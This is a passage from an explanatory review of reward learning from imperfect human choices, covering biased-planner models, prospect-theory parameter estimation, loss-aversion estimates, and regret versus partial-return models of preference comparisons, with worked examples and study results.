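A similarity of 1 means that the weights have the right proportions. A return of 1 is the best possible, and 0 is what the car earns by driving straight at constant speed. Drivers with the longest horizon merged in much the same way whatever their speed weight, so the program learned almost nothing about that weight. Drivers with shorter horizons left the road to overtake if their speed weight was high enough. Returns differed much less across the three horizons than the recovered weights did. A poorly recovered reward still produced decent driving in the same situation, although it might not in a different one. The approximate method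 also started its search from the true weights, an advantage it would not have in a real application.

### The cost of assuming rationality

Chan and colleagues then had the program assume the logit rule with β = 10 when the simulated person had one of the other biases. In both the random environments and the driving simulator, this error harmed the program's inferences far more than differences between correctly modelled biases did. In some cases the program did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs.

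This happens because a bias pushes many choices in the same direction, and the program counts each of them as new evidence. On the icy grid, a person who plans four steps ahead heads for a small reward nearby because the larger one is beyond that horizon. A program that assumes the logit rule infers that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the larger one, and it assigns this conclusion a higher probability with every step. If it ends up giving the true candidate a probability of 0.1%, its log loss is 6.9, well above the 4.16 it would get by assigning equal probability to all 64 candidates.

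A roughly correct model was often enough to avoid this. In many cases, the program did much better than under the logit rule when it was given the right type of bias but the wrong strength. It also did better when it modeled a short horizon as a low γ, or the reverse. These results agree with the experiments by Hong and colleagues, in which smaller errors in the model led to smaller errors in the reward. However, this approach still requires someone to know which kind of bias is at work, and each simulated person had only one bias.

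### Learning the planner from data

If nobody knows which biases people have, a program could try to learn the planner along with the reward. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests this with a neural network whose structure imitates repeated Bellman updates. The network takes a map and a reward for each square and predicts what the person will do. Training can fit behaviour by adjusting the network when the rewards are known, the rewards when the network is fixed, or both at once.

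Different combinations of planner and reward can produce the same behaviour, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in all similar tasks, and added one of two further assumptions. The first was that the true rewards are known for some tasks. They learned the planner from 7,000 such tasks, then inferred the rewards for another 1,000. The second, which required no known rewards, was that people are close to optimal, so training began with a network that already imitated an optimal planner.

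The tasks were mazes of 14 by 14 squares with seven rewards or penalties. There were twelve kinds of simulated people: an optimal one, five biased ones, and a noisy version of each that followed the logit rule. To score an inferred reward, Shah and colleagues planned optimally with it and measured what percentage of the maximum true reward the resulting behaviour earned. The table gives these percentages for some of the simulated people. Its last column gives the results for an exact planning algorithm that used no neural network and assumed nearly optimal choices.

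| Simulated person | Network that assumes the logit rule | Learned planner, some rewards known | Learned planner, no rewards known | Exact planner that assumes near-optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive hyperbolic | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Short horizon | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Optimal, noisy | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Naive hyperbolic, noisy | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
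| Overconfident, noisy | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
| Average of all twelve | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

Learning the planner beat assuming the logit rule by 7 to 10 points on average when both used the same kind of network. With some rewards known, the gains among noisy people were largest for hyperbolic discounters. The logit rule was correct for noisy people without another bias, and learning the planner made almost no difference for them.

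Shah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the gain from learning the bias is small compared with the loss from planning with a neural network. They base this on the result for the optimal person, for whom the exact planner reached 98.1%. The exact planner also did better than the learned planners for people who were biased but not noisy, because these people usually ended up at the best square and stayed there. With noisy people it often failed almost completely. The natural comparison for noisy people would be an exact planner that assumes the logit rule, but the study did not include one, so it is unclear whether a learned planner would beat a well-implemented logit model.

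The experiments also show that choosing a method by how well it predicts actions can select a nearly useless reward. Without the optimal starting point, joint training produced a planner and reward that predicted 72.4% of the optimal person's actions after the maze walls had moved, more than any other method, but earned only 2.6% of the maximum reward. The exact planner's inferred reward earned 98.1%, although the planner predicted only 25.7% of those actions, partly because several actions are often equally good.

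### Inferring how long people think

Between assuming one bias and learning an arbitrary planner, a program can assume that people use a sensible planning method but stop early. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, treat the stopping point as an unknown budget b:

P(action) = Σ over b of P(b) · P(action given the reward and b steps of computation)

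The program estimates both the reward and the distribution of budgets. This takes little computation for algorithms that improve an answer step by step, because running one up to the largest budget also produces the answers for all smaller budgets.

Such a model can explain a pattern that the logit rule cannot. Suppose a person walks to an orange star when the route is easy to find, but settles for a blue one when the route to the orange star is equally long and harder to find. The logit rule depends only on how good the options are, so it predicts the same choice both times.

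In the first test, simulated people searched for the best of five exits from a maze, looking 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead. The budget model predicted 44% of their next moves and the logit model 20%. The budget model also recovered the budgets almost perfectly, whereas the logit model estimated about the same β for all five groups. The simulated people followed exactly the process the budget model assumes, including the rule of thumb for judging squares at the edge of their search, so the test shows how well the model can do under ideal conditions.

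The advantage nearly vanished with human data. In a game in which one player describes a colour and another picks it out, accuracy was 84.0% with budgets estimated by player skill, compared with 83.9% for the logit version. With budgets estimated by difficulty, it was 82.7%, compared with 83.5%. In chess, the budget model predicted about 44.2% of moves, and the best alternative, an existing model that varies how widely a player searches, predicted 43.8%. Chess therefore did not test the logit rule itself. As expected, the estimated budgets rose with players' ratings and with the time available per move.

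The chess program also estimated the value of each position before it fitted the budgets, and it assumed that players want to win. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) likewise recovers what simulated drivers fail to notice in real traffic scenes, but only when the reward is known. Neither result shows that a better model of the planner leads to a better estimate of the reward.

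Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, inferred both the reward and how far ahead people planned from human play in two games. In one game 52 people crossed a road on foot, and in the other 47 people overtook cars on a highway. The method trained several policies on one shared reward, each with a different planning depth, and a separate network set the weight of each depth in each situation. Accuracy on new episodes was 64.7% for the pedestrians and 71.8% for the drivers, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. Part of the gain may come from mixing several policies, which adds flexibility whatever the policies represent. The inferred reward was consistent with the one from the standard method, so in these games a more realistic planner improved the predictions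 without clearly changing the estimate of what people wanted.

### Preferences and mistakes in language models

Language models can also act against their apparent preferences, and researchers can question them thousands of times under controlled conditions. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had three models of about 30 billion parameters play games in which each model chose how much to contribute to a common good or take from a shared resource. Each game lasted one to five rounds, and the other player was a simple program.

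The preference part of their model weighs the player's own payoff, the partner's payoff, the gap between the two, and the effect on the environment. The other part describes how choices fall short of those preferences:

P(action) = (1 − ε) · [(1 − ω) · p_full + ω · p_one] + ε / (number of actions)

Both p_full and p_one are logit rules that include a tendency to repeat the previous action. The first uses values calculated over the rest of the game, with a fitted discount, and the second uses values for the current round only. ω is the probability of this short-sighted play, and ε is the probability of a random action.

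Abels and colleagues separate the two parts mainly through the design of the games. Short-sightedness and discounting have no effect in the last round, because there is nothing left to plan for, while choices in earlier rounds show how far ahead the model looks. The model plays 100 of each game's 500 scenarios ten times each, which shows how erratic its choices are. Payoffs and environmental stakes vary across scenarios so that different motives favour different actions. The prompt states the partner's strategy, which prevents wrong guesses about the partner from being mistaken for selfishness. Choosing informative scenarios is becoming a research topic itself. In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026), a program selects the environments that should reveal most about a planner's limits.

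Some of the separation comes from assumptions. The magnitudes of the weights on payoffs, inequality and the environment must add up to 1, which fixes their overall scale, since choices alone cannot separate that scale from β. Priors favour far-sighted and consistent play unless the data contradict it. When a low contribution could reflect either indifference to the partner or poor planning, Bayesian estimation keeps both explanations and widens the uncertainty about the preferences.

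To check the estimates, Abels and colleagues instructed the models to adopt 23 sets of priorities. The correlation between intended and estimated weights was between 0.87 and 0.92 in the three games. The estimates clearly distinguished extreme weights but not closer ones. For example, intended weights of 1/3 and 1/2 on material payoffs led to average estimates of 0.47 and 0.48.

The full model also predicted new choices better than several simpler ones. One fitted the preferences but assumed nearly perfect choices, and another fitted β but fixed the preferences at their intended values. None fitted both the preferences and β while leaving out short-sightedness, repetition and random lapses. The comparison therefore shows that allowing for mistakes improves predictions, but not that these three flaws add anything to an ordinary logit rule.

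Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not uniquely separate preferences from flaws. When they told the models to care only about the environment, the average estimated weight on it was 0.99 in a game about preventing a collective loss and 0.42 in one about a shared resource. The models may have followed the instruction less closely in the second game, or the estimate may reflect a planning error that the five behavioural parameters cannot represent.

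## Simulations of risky choices under prospect theory

Biased planners make mistakes when planning many steps ahead, but people also depart from standard models in one-step choices with known odds. Most reward-learning methods assume that the value of an option with an uncertain outcome is its expected utility, the average of its possible rewards weighted by their probabilities. Prospect theory replaces this average with a different formula but does not specify the noise in people's choices, so researchers can still put its values into the logit rule.

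### Cumulative prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky published the original version of prospect theory in 1979. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) introduced cumulative prospect theory, the version most researchers now use, and estimated its parameters from the choices of 25 graduate students. Over three one-hour sessions, the students chose between gambles and sure amounts of money, which showed what sure amount each student considered equivalent to each gamble.

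The reference point that separates gains from losses is usually what a person has now, and it can strongly affect choices. In one problem, the students compared a coin flip that would lose $20 or win $50 with one that would lose $50 or win a larger prize. The median student found the two equally attractive when the larger prize was $112. Tversky and Kahneman also posed the problem with $70 added to every outcome, so that nobody could lose. If choices didn't depend on a reference point, the required prize should have risen by about $70, to $182, but the median student required only $149.

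The value function turns gains and losses into subjective values. With the median estimates from 1992, it is

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain x

v(−x) = −2.25 · x^0.88 for a loss of size x

The exponent of 0.88 means that each extra dollar changes the value less as the amounts grow. The factor of 2.25 is the loss aversion parameter λ. With these parameters, a gain of $100 has a value of 57.5, and a loss of $100 has a value of −129.5.

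People also treat probabilities as if they were different from the stated ones. The weighting function is

w(p) = p^g / [p^g + (1 − p)^g]^(1/g)

where g is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. At g = 1 the weight equals the probability. Below 1, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones.

| Stated probability | Weight for a gain | Weight for a loss |
|---|---|---|
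| 1% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 18.6% | 17.0% |
| 50% | 42.1% | 45.4% |
| 90% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| 99% | 91.2% | 94.5% |

If an option has several possible losses, the weighting function w applies to cumulative probabilities, starting from the worst loss. With a 1% chance of losing $100 and a separate 1% chance of losing $50, the larger loss gets the decision weight w(1%) = 4.0%. The smaller one gets w(2%) − w(1%) = 2.3%, although it is just as likely. Gains work the same way, starting from the best one. The option's value is the sum of v(x) times the decision weight over all outcomes.

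These formulas predict that people avoid risk when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely, and seek it when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies.

### A rare accident

Suppose a person can pay $2 or accept a 1% chance of losing $100. The gamble's expected loss is $1, so someone who maximizes expected utility with money as the reward takes the gamble. Under prospect theory, the gamble has a value of 0.040 · (−129.5) = −5.1 and the sure loss has a value of −2.25 · 2^0.88 = −4.1, so the person pays the $2.

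The reversal comes entirely from overweighting the small probability. Loss aversion has no effect on it, because λ multiplies both values. The curvature of the value function favours the gamble, which would be only as bad as a sure loss of $0.53 if the person weighted the 1% correctly.

Now suppose a program uses expected utility, and a sure payment of $2 is known to lower the person's utility by 2 points. If the person would rather pay than face a 1% chance of the accident, that chance must lower expected utility by at least 2 points under this model. The program will therefore estimate that the accident itself lowers utility by at least 200 points, which counts the person's attitude to risk as part of how bad the accident is.

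The mistake leads to bad predictions when the odds change. With a cost of 200, the program predicts that the same person would pay up to $100 to avoid a 50% chance of the accident. The median student in Tversky and Kahneman's study considered a 50% chance of losing $100 equivalent to a sure loss of just $42, so an assistant that relied on the program's reward would buy far too much protection.

Expected utility is hard to fit to the students' answers, even if a program estimates the disutility of each loss separately. Their median answers treated a 25% chance of losing $100 as equivalent to a sure loss of $23.50, and a 10% chance of losing $200 as equivalent to a sure loss of $23. Under expected utility, losing $200 must then be about 2.5 times as bad as losing $100. But they also treated a 50% chance of losing $200 as equivalent to a sure loss of $89. Since losing $89 is no worse than losing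 $100, losing $200 can be at most twice as bad as losing $100. A program could detect this conflict only if its data included several probabilities and several amounts.

The 1% example is also outside the range where the 1992 formula fits well. Tversky and Kahneman describe the formula as a reasonably good approximation for probabilities between 5% and 95%. For a 5% chance of losing $100, it gives an equivalent sure loss of $8.30, and the students' median was $8. For 1% chances of losing $200 and $400, it gives $5.10 and $10.20, but the medians were $3 and $14. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them altogether. If someone ignored the risk of an accident, the program would make the opposite error and estimate a cost that is too low.

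### A simulated robot among pedestrians

*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a program can avoid this error by fitting prospect theory. A simulated robot had to get past pedestrians in corridors, doorways, intersections and open spaces. In each scene it could take one of seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. Because pedestrians' movements vary, Tung and colleagues simulated each action 50 times and treated the results as its possible outcomes.

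The true reward was a weighted sum of five features of each outcome: progress towards the goal (0.30), distance from the nearest pedestrian (0.10), smoothness of the path (0.05), collisions (−0.25) and making pedestrians change course (−0.20).

Three synthetic teachers compared pairs of actions using the logit rule. One valued actions by expected utility. The other two used prospect theory, one with the 1992 parameter values and one with stronger biases (exponents of 0.80, a λ of 3 and weighting parameters of 0.50). Tung and colleagues then trained two learners on the comparisons. One assumed expected utility and estimated only the five reward weights. The other estimated the weights and the prospect-theory parameters together.

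Each learner's score was its regret in new scenes, the difference in value between the action the teacher would choose and the action the learner chose. Every test used five random seeds. With both prospect-theoretic teachers, the regret of the prospect-theoretic learner fell steadily as it received more comparisons, while that of the expected-utility learner remained higher. With the expected-utility teacher, the expected-utility learner had the lowest regret. Expected utility is the special case of prospect theory in which the exponents, λ and the weighting parameters all equal 1, so the prospect-theoretic learner could also have represented this teacher, but it had to use some of its data to learn those parameter values.

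No people took part in the study, and the richer learner used the same family of formulas as the simulated teachers. The result therefore resembles Chan and colleagues' finding that a program does better when it is given the right kind of bias to model. It does not show that people judge robots this way, or that the richer learner would still do better if people weighed risks by some other rule.

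Regret also does not show whether the learner recovered the true reward, because it measures how well the learner's actions suit the teacher, including the teacher's attitude to risk. Tung and colleagues do not compare the learned weights with the true ones. An expected-utility learner with perfect weights could still have regret because its actions would not reflect the teacher's exaggerated fear of rare collisions. A robot should act on that fear only if it reflects what people want. If the fear is a misjudgement, the robot should combine the learned weights with the true probabilities.

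The milder teacher is also more sensitive to rare events than the 1992 students were. Tung and colleagues put the 1992 parameter values into a different weighting function, by the economist Drazen Prelec:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^g)

Suppose a collision is the worst of the 50 outcomes, counts as a loss and has a probability of 2%. The teacher with stronger biases gives it a weight of 13.8%. With g = 0.69, Prelec's function gives it 7.7% and the 1992 function gives it 6.2%. The same parameter value can therefore describe different attitudes to risk in different functions, so researchers cannot safely copy it from one to the other.

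### Which questions identify which parameter

In the simulation, the learner knew the odds of every outcome. To estimate prospect theory's parameters from people's choices, researchers also need to know the odds, and they need to ask questions that let them distinguish each parameter's effect.

| Unknown | Questions that help reveal it |
|---|---|
| Exponent and weighting for gains | Gambles over gains with varied, stated odds, including some with two different prizes |
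| Exponent and weighting for losses | The same kinds of gambles over losses |
| Loss aversion (λ) | Gambles that mix gains and losses |
| Reference point | The same gambles with a fixed sum added to every outcome |

The two different prizes are necessary because a gamble that pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing cannot separate the effect of the exponent a from that of the weighting function w. The equivalent sure amount is x · w(p)^(1/a), which stays the same for every prize and probability if the exponent is doubled and every weight is squared. A gamble that pays $150 or $50 can separate the two effects because the exponent then also affects how much better the larger prize is than the smaller one. Assuming a particular formula for the weights can separate them too, but the answer then depends on the formula.

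Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* that choices between losses cannot identify λ, because it cancels out of the comparison. With the logit rule, λ multiplies every difference between two losses, as does the rationality parameter β, so these choices identify only their product.

When a gamble can bring either a gain or a loss, the predicted choice can depend on the loss-aversion coefficient λ. *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) compares a safe bet with a 95% chance of winning €20 to a risky one with a 51% chance of winning €50, a 5% chance of breaking even and a 44% chance of losing €5. The risky bet has the higher expected payoff, €23.30 against €19. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 exponents and probability weights, prospect theory predicts that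 people prefer the safe bet only if λ is above 1.3.

Even with a mixed gamble, the estimate of λ depends on the other parameters. The median student in Tversky and Kahneman's study accepted a coin flip that could lose $100 if the possible gain was at least $202. With a linear value function and no probability weighting, this answer implies a λ of 2.02. With their 1992 exponents and probability weights, it implies 1.72. If λ were 2.25 with those same exponents and weights, the student would have required a possible gain of at least $274. The 1992 parameters therefore do not reproduce the answers to the questions that measure loss aversion most directly.

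If gains and losses have different exponents, λ also depends on the unit of measurement. With exponents of 0.88 for gains and 0.80 for losses, a λ of 2 in dollars becomes 2.9 in cents, though the person's choices are the same. A learned reward has no natural unit like the dollar, so a λ estimated alongside it means little unless the exponents are equal.

The reference point can be uncertain even in a laboratory. Someone who receives $50 from an experimenter and then loses $20 of it may feel a loss of $20 or a gain of $30. In *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, Harrison and Swarthout (2016) studied undergraduates and business students who played for real money, and found that most behaved as if they evaluated the net payment. For most of them, a model that assumed a loss of $20 would have used the wrong reference point, whatever its parameter values.

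### Recovering the parameters of one person

Even when the questions identify every parameter in principle, a realistic number of answers may be too few to estimate them well. Parameter-recovery studies check this on simulated people whose parameters are known.

Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory*, found that the model can produce loss aversion even when its loss aversion parameter, λ, is 1, if the exponents for gains and losses differ. For example, with exponents of 0.70 for gains and 0.88 for losses, a loss of $100 counts 2.3 times as much as a gain of $100. Estimating all three parameters together may then give a λ near 1 for someone who strongly dislikes losses. Forcing the two exponents to be equal removes this ambiguity.

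In *You Cannot Accurately Estimate An Individual's Loss Aversion Using An Accept-Reject Task*, Walasek and Stewart made the estimation problem as easy as they could. They simulated people who accepted or rejected 50/50 gambles, with linear value functions and no distortion of probabilities. The only complication was a general tendency to accept or reject gambles regardless of the amounts, which Walasek and Stewart had needed to fit real participants' choices. Each simulated person judged 100 gambles, with gains and losses from $2 to $20. When the true loss aversion λ was 2.25, the estimate was below 1.99 in 30% of cases and above 2.62 in another 30%.

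The estimates vary so much because a person may reject a gamble out of loss aversion or a general reluctance to gamble, and both explanations fit nearly the same answers. The number of gambles a person accepted was easier to recover than the reason. In a second simulation, with a true λ of 1.26 and 64 gambles per person, the middle half of the estimates spanned 0.21, which narrowed to 0.07 with ten times as many gambles. Walasek and Stewart argue that other noise models, including the Gaussian noise of the probit model, would not help, because the difficulty is in finding the boundary between accepted and rejected gambles, not in how sharply people's choices change across it.

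Averages are much more reliable. In the second simulation, the estimates for individuals had a standard deviation of 0.15, so the mean of 50 people would have a standard error of 0.02. This suits a reward model that learns one set of parameters for all labellers better than one that adapts to each labeller. But an average does not help determine whether one user is cautious about losses or simply dislikes a particular outcome.

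The choice of gambles also affects how well parameters can be estimated. Broomell and Bhatia (2014), in *Parameter recovery for decision modeling using choice data*, measured how well different sets of gambles discriminate between parameter values. Sloman, Broomell and Kusuma (2020), in *Diagnosing pervasive issues with parameter estimation*, showed that this also depends on the person choosing. They simulated 300 people who each chose one gamble from each of 200 random pairs, all over gains, and estimated only the exponent. The estimates were precise for people with an exponent of 0.8 but widely scattered for those with 0.2, because at low exponents all prizes have similar values and a change in the exponent barely affects any choice. Gambles selected to improve estimates of low exponents gave better estimates at 0.2 and 0.5 and slightly worse ones at 0.8. A researcher would therefore need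 a rough idea of a person's exponent to choose the best gambles for estimating it.

Hierarchical methods reduce the noise by estimating everyone's parameters together and pulling unusual individual estimates towards the group. Murphy and ten Brincke report significantly more reliable estimates for individuals with such a method in *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory*. If two sets of parameters fit one person's answers almost equally well, the method favours the set that is more common in the group. This is statistically sensible, but it means that other people's answers decide between the two sets.

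### How large loss aversion is

Many simulations still use the λ of 2.25 from the 25 students. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102. The λ of 2.25 is somewhat above this mean, and the λ of 3 in the second teacher of Tung and colleagues is well above it.

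Individual estimates vary widely around this mean. In the 2021 version of the analysis, 94% of the estimates were above 1, the value at which losses and gains count equally, but the median was only 1.69. A few very large estimates pulled the mean up. Differences in study design, such as the type of participant or the shape of the value function, explained just 14% of the variation between estimates.

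The mean also depends on which studies researchers include and how they analyse them. Brown and colleagues found that unpublished papers reported values about 0.27 lower than published ones, though this difference could be due to chance. They also cite a 2018 reanalysis by Walasek and colleagues, which fitted a single model to the original data from 17 articles and obtained an average λ of 1.31. With straight value functions and no probability weighting, a person with this λ would need a possible gain of about $131 to accept a coin flip that could lose $100. At the larger mean, the gain would have to be about $196.

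These numbers mostly describe choices about money, since 154 of the 185 studies in the 2021 version used monetary rewards. A λ of about 2 is a reasonable starting point for a gamble over dollars, but there is little reason to expect the same value for choices about a robot's distance from pedestrians or the quality of an essay.

### Why finished texts reveal so little about risk

When labellers compare two responses from a language model, both texts are already complete. The model may have sampled the words at random, but the labellers see only the resulting text, not the probabilities. Each option is therefore certain and has a decision weight of 1, so the comparison contains no information about probability weighting.

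The value function still applies, but the program cannot use the data to separate it from the reward. Suppose people choose response A over B 73% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 96%. With β = 1, a plain logit model fits these percentages with rewards of 1, 0 and −2.25. A model with B as the reference point, λ = 2.25, exponents of 1 and rewards of 1, 0 and −1 fits them equally well. Any increasing value function fits as well as any other, because the program can adjust the rewards to compensate. Methods that train on finished texts, including KTO, must therefore assume a shape for the value function.

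Some texts do have uncertain consequences. For example, one of two backup programs might be faster but have a small chance of deleting the user's files. A labeller who prefers the slower program may believe the chance is 1% but treat it as 4%, as the 1992 formula predicts, or may believe it is 4% and weigh it correctly. Because both explanations lead to the same choice, researchers would have to tell labellers the odds, such as 1 deletion in 100 runs, and vary them between comparisons to separate the two.

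## Studies of human choices: which model fits people

Experimenters usually teach people a reward, such as points in a game, and check which model best predicts their choices. Some also fit a reward to those choices and test whether a system trained on the fitted reward does well under the reward they taught.

### Adding up rewards or judging decisions

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people compare two clips by their partial returns, the sum of the rewards in each. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives an example in which this seems wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet, so its rewards add up to zero. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape and loses some reward. The speeding car has the higher partial return, but most people would probably prefer the clip of the escape.

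The alternative is that people compare regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour:

regret = V(start) − [rewards in the clip + V(end)]

Here V is the most reward the car could still earn from a given position. A clip of perfect play has a regret of 0. The speeding car has high regret because it has turned a safe position into a nearly hopeless one.

A delivery van is six moves from its destination. Each move costs $1, except the last, which earns $50, so the van can still earn $45. In clip A, it drives three squares towards the destination. In clip B, it moves onto a coin one square further away, returns, and moves onto the coin again. The coin pays $1 each time.

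| Clip | Rewards in the clip | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −$3 | $48 | $0 |
| B | −$1 | $44 | $2 |

With β = 1, the partial-return model predicts that people choose B 88% of the time, while the regret model predicts that they choose A 88% of the time. Both models use the logit rule with logistic noise and differ only in what people are assumed to compare. When an action's outcome is uncertain, regret depends on its average result, so buying a lottery ticket that loses money on average has positive regret even if the ticket wins.

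### Fifty people and a delivery van

To compare the models, the 2022 study taught people a game of this kind on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and brick roads and roadblocks added to the cost of a move. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most three moves long. The study recruited 143 people online but excluded 58 who did poorly on a comprehension test and 35 who preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep. The remaining 50 people made 1,812 choices.

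The table shows each model's average log loss on choices that the researchers had not used to fit it.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Separate weights for V(start), rewards and V(end) | 0.548 |

With these losses, the typical probability assigned to a person's actual answer is 54% under partial return, 56% under regret and 58% under the model with three weights. Regret clearly fits better than partial return, but it still leaves much of people's choices unexplained. With the weight on rewards set to 1, the best-fitting weights were 0.94 for V(end) and −0.53 for V(start), compared with 1 and −1 in the regret model. People cared almost as much about where a clip led as about what it earned, but they adjusted for where it started only about half as much as the regret model assumes.

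Adding a fixed chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues did, improved none of the three models. But the researchers had already removed many inattentive people, so ordinary labellers may still sometimes answer at random.

They also fitted rewards to the choices and computed the best policy for each reward. On a scale where random moves score 0 and the best policy scores 1, policies from both models always scored above 0.9 with about 180 choices or more. With 18 to 91 choices, the regret model's policies passed 0.9 more often. The three-weight model predicted choices best, but its policies were no better than the regret model's.

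The difference was much larger when the researchers used only the 1,437 choices from the first stage of the study. The regret model scored 0.999 and the partial-return model scored −12.7, far worse than random moves. In this stage, the two clips in a pair always had the same number of moves before any ending, so adding $2 to the reward for every move raised both partial returns equally and changed no prediction. Under the partial-return model, the choices therefore fit equally well whether a move costs $1 or earns $1, and if moving earns money, the van does best by never delivering anything. Regret avoids this problem because a change in the reward per move also changes V.

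The researchers collected the second-stage data specifically to help the partial-return model. The data included pairs in which one clip ended earlier than the other, and the model performed well with these pairs. Its failure therefore came from a lack of identifiability that better questions could fix, whereas the difference in predictive loss is evidence about how people judge clips.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

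Partial return has worked well in many systems despite fitting people poorly. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. If people compare regret but a program assumes partial return, it learns approximately the optimal advantage, which is the value of an action minus the value of the best action available, and then uses it as if it were the reward.

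In the van example, each move towards the destination has an advantage of 0, and each move onto the coin has an advantage of −1. A system that maximizes the sum of the exact advantages always chooses a best action, so the mistake does no harm. It can also speed up learning, because each score already reflects the later consequences of the action. In simulations, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience with the learned advantages than with the true reward.

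Errors in the learned advantages can still matter. If the advantages in a loop of moves add up to slightly more than zero, the system can repeat the loop forever and never finish the task. If every loop has a negative total, the system will try to finish even when it should continue. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 simulations with synthetic preferences, comparing treating the advantages as rewards with taking the action that has the highest advantage. Performance differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of them the loop totals correctly predicted which method would do better.

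For language models, the choice between partial return and regret often makes no difference. If two complete answers to the same prompt each end the conversation, V(start) is the same for both and V(end) is zero, so the two models make identical predictions. The models can differ in a longer conversation, where a clarifying question may bring little immediate reward but lead to a much better answer later. Knox and colleagues point out that developers of chat systems, including ChatGPT, trained them to maximize the score of each response without counting later turns. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, but it makes sense if the score is an advantage, because labellers have then already taken later turns into account.

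### When people expect the wrong thing

The regret model assumes that people know what the best continuation would be. In many tasks they don't, and that is often why they want help from an AI system. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, replace the best continuation with the one that the person expects:

bootstrapped return = rewards in the clip + the person's estimate of the reward that will follow

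Suppose a robot is looking for treasure on the right side of a grid. In one clip, it loses 1 point and ends at the left edge. In another, it loses 2 points and ends closer to the treasure. A person who wrongly believes that the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right may choose the first clip. A program that assumes people choose by regret, and is told that the left edge is a dead end, can explain this choice only by inferring a large reward there. With the bootstrapped model, the program can instead infer that the person expects good things to follow from the left edge.

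Two clips that end in the same place share the same estimate of the future, so a choice between them depends only on the rewards along the way. Other comparisons then reveal what the person expects from each position. Marklund and Van Roy prove that preferences over all possible clips determine a reward that ranks complete futures as the person does, even if the person's beliefs are wrong. The proof assumes that

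- some reward function describes the person's preferences over complete futures,
- the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it, and
- in that imagined future, the place where a clip ends has no permanent effect on what happens.

The theorem covers noise-free preferences, but Marklund and Van Roy also combine the model with the logit rule and recover rewards from simulated people with mistaken beliefs. The model adds a second unknown function, the person's expectations, which the program must learn from the same choices.

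The delivery data give this model some indirect support. If people's expectations are correct, the bootstrapped model gives V(start) a weight of 0, and the fitted weight of −0.53 is about halfway between 0 and the regret model's −1. But the 2022 study also trained policies with this version of the model, and they were no better than those trained with the regret model. The people in the study had practised the game and passed a test on its rules, so the study provides little evidence about people who misunderstand the environment, the case Marklund and Van Roy designed their model for.

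### Predicting a partner who avoids risk

A robot working beside a person may need to predict what the person will do next, whether or not it learns what they want. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) compared two models for making this prediction. The noisy-rational model applies the logit rule to expected reward, and the risk-aware model applies it to values from cumulative prospect theory.

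In a survey, 30 people imagined driving a rental car towards a yellow light. Running a red light would cost $500, while stopping would make them late and lead to a smaller fine. When the light had a 95% chance of turning red, stopping was better on average, most people stopped, and the risk-aware and noisy-rational models fitted about equally well. When the chance was 5%, accelerating was better on average, but most people still stopped, and the risk-aware model fitted much better. Across all conditions, the logarithm of the KL divergence between actual and predicted choices averaged −5.7 for the risk-aware model and −3.3 for the noisy-rational model, where lower is better.

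Prospect theory plausibly explains this caution. Under Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, people would pay up to about $41 to avoid a 5% chance of losing $500, although the expected loss is $25.

The other task was to stack cups with a robot. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 if it stood but collapsed 80% of the time, for an average of 21. Most of the 50 people who answered an online survey chose the stable tower. The difference in fit was even larger, at −8.7 compared with −1.3.

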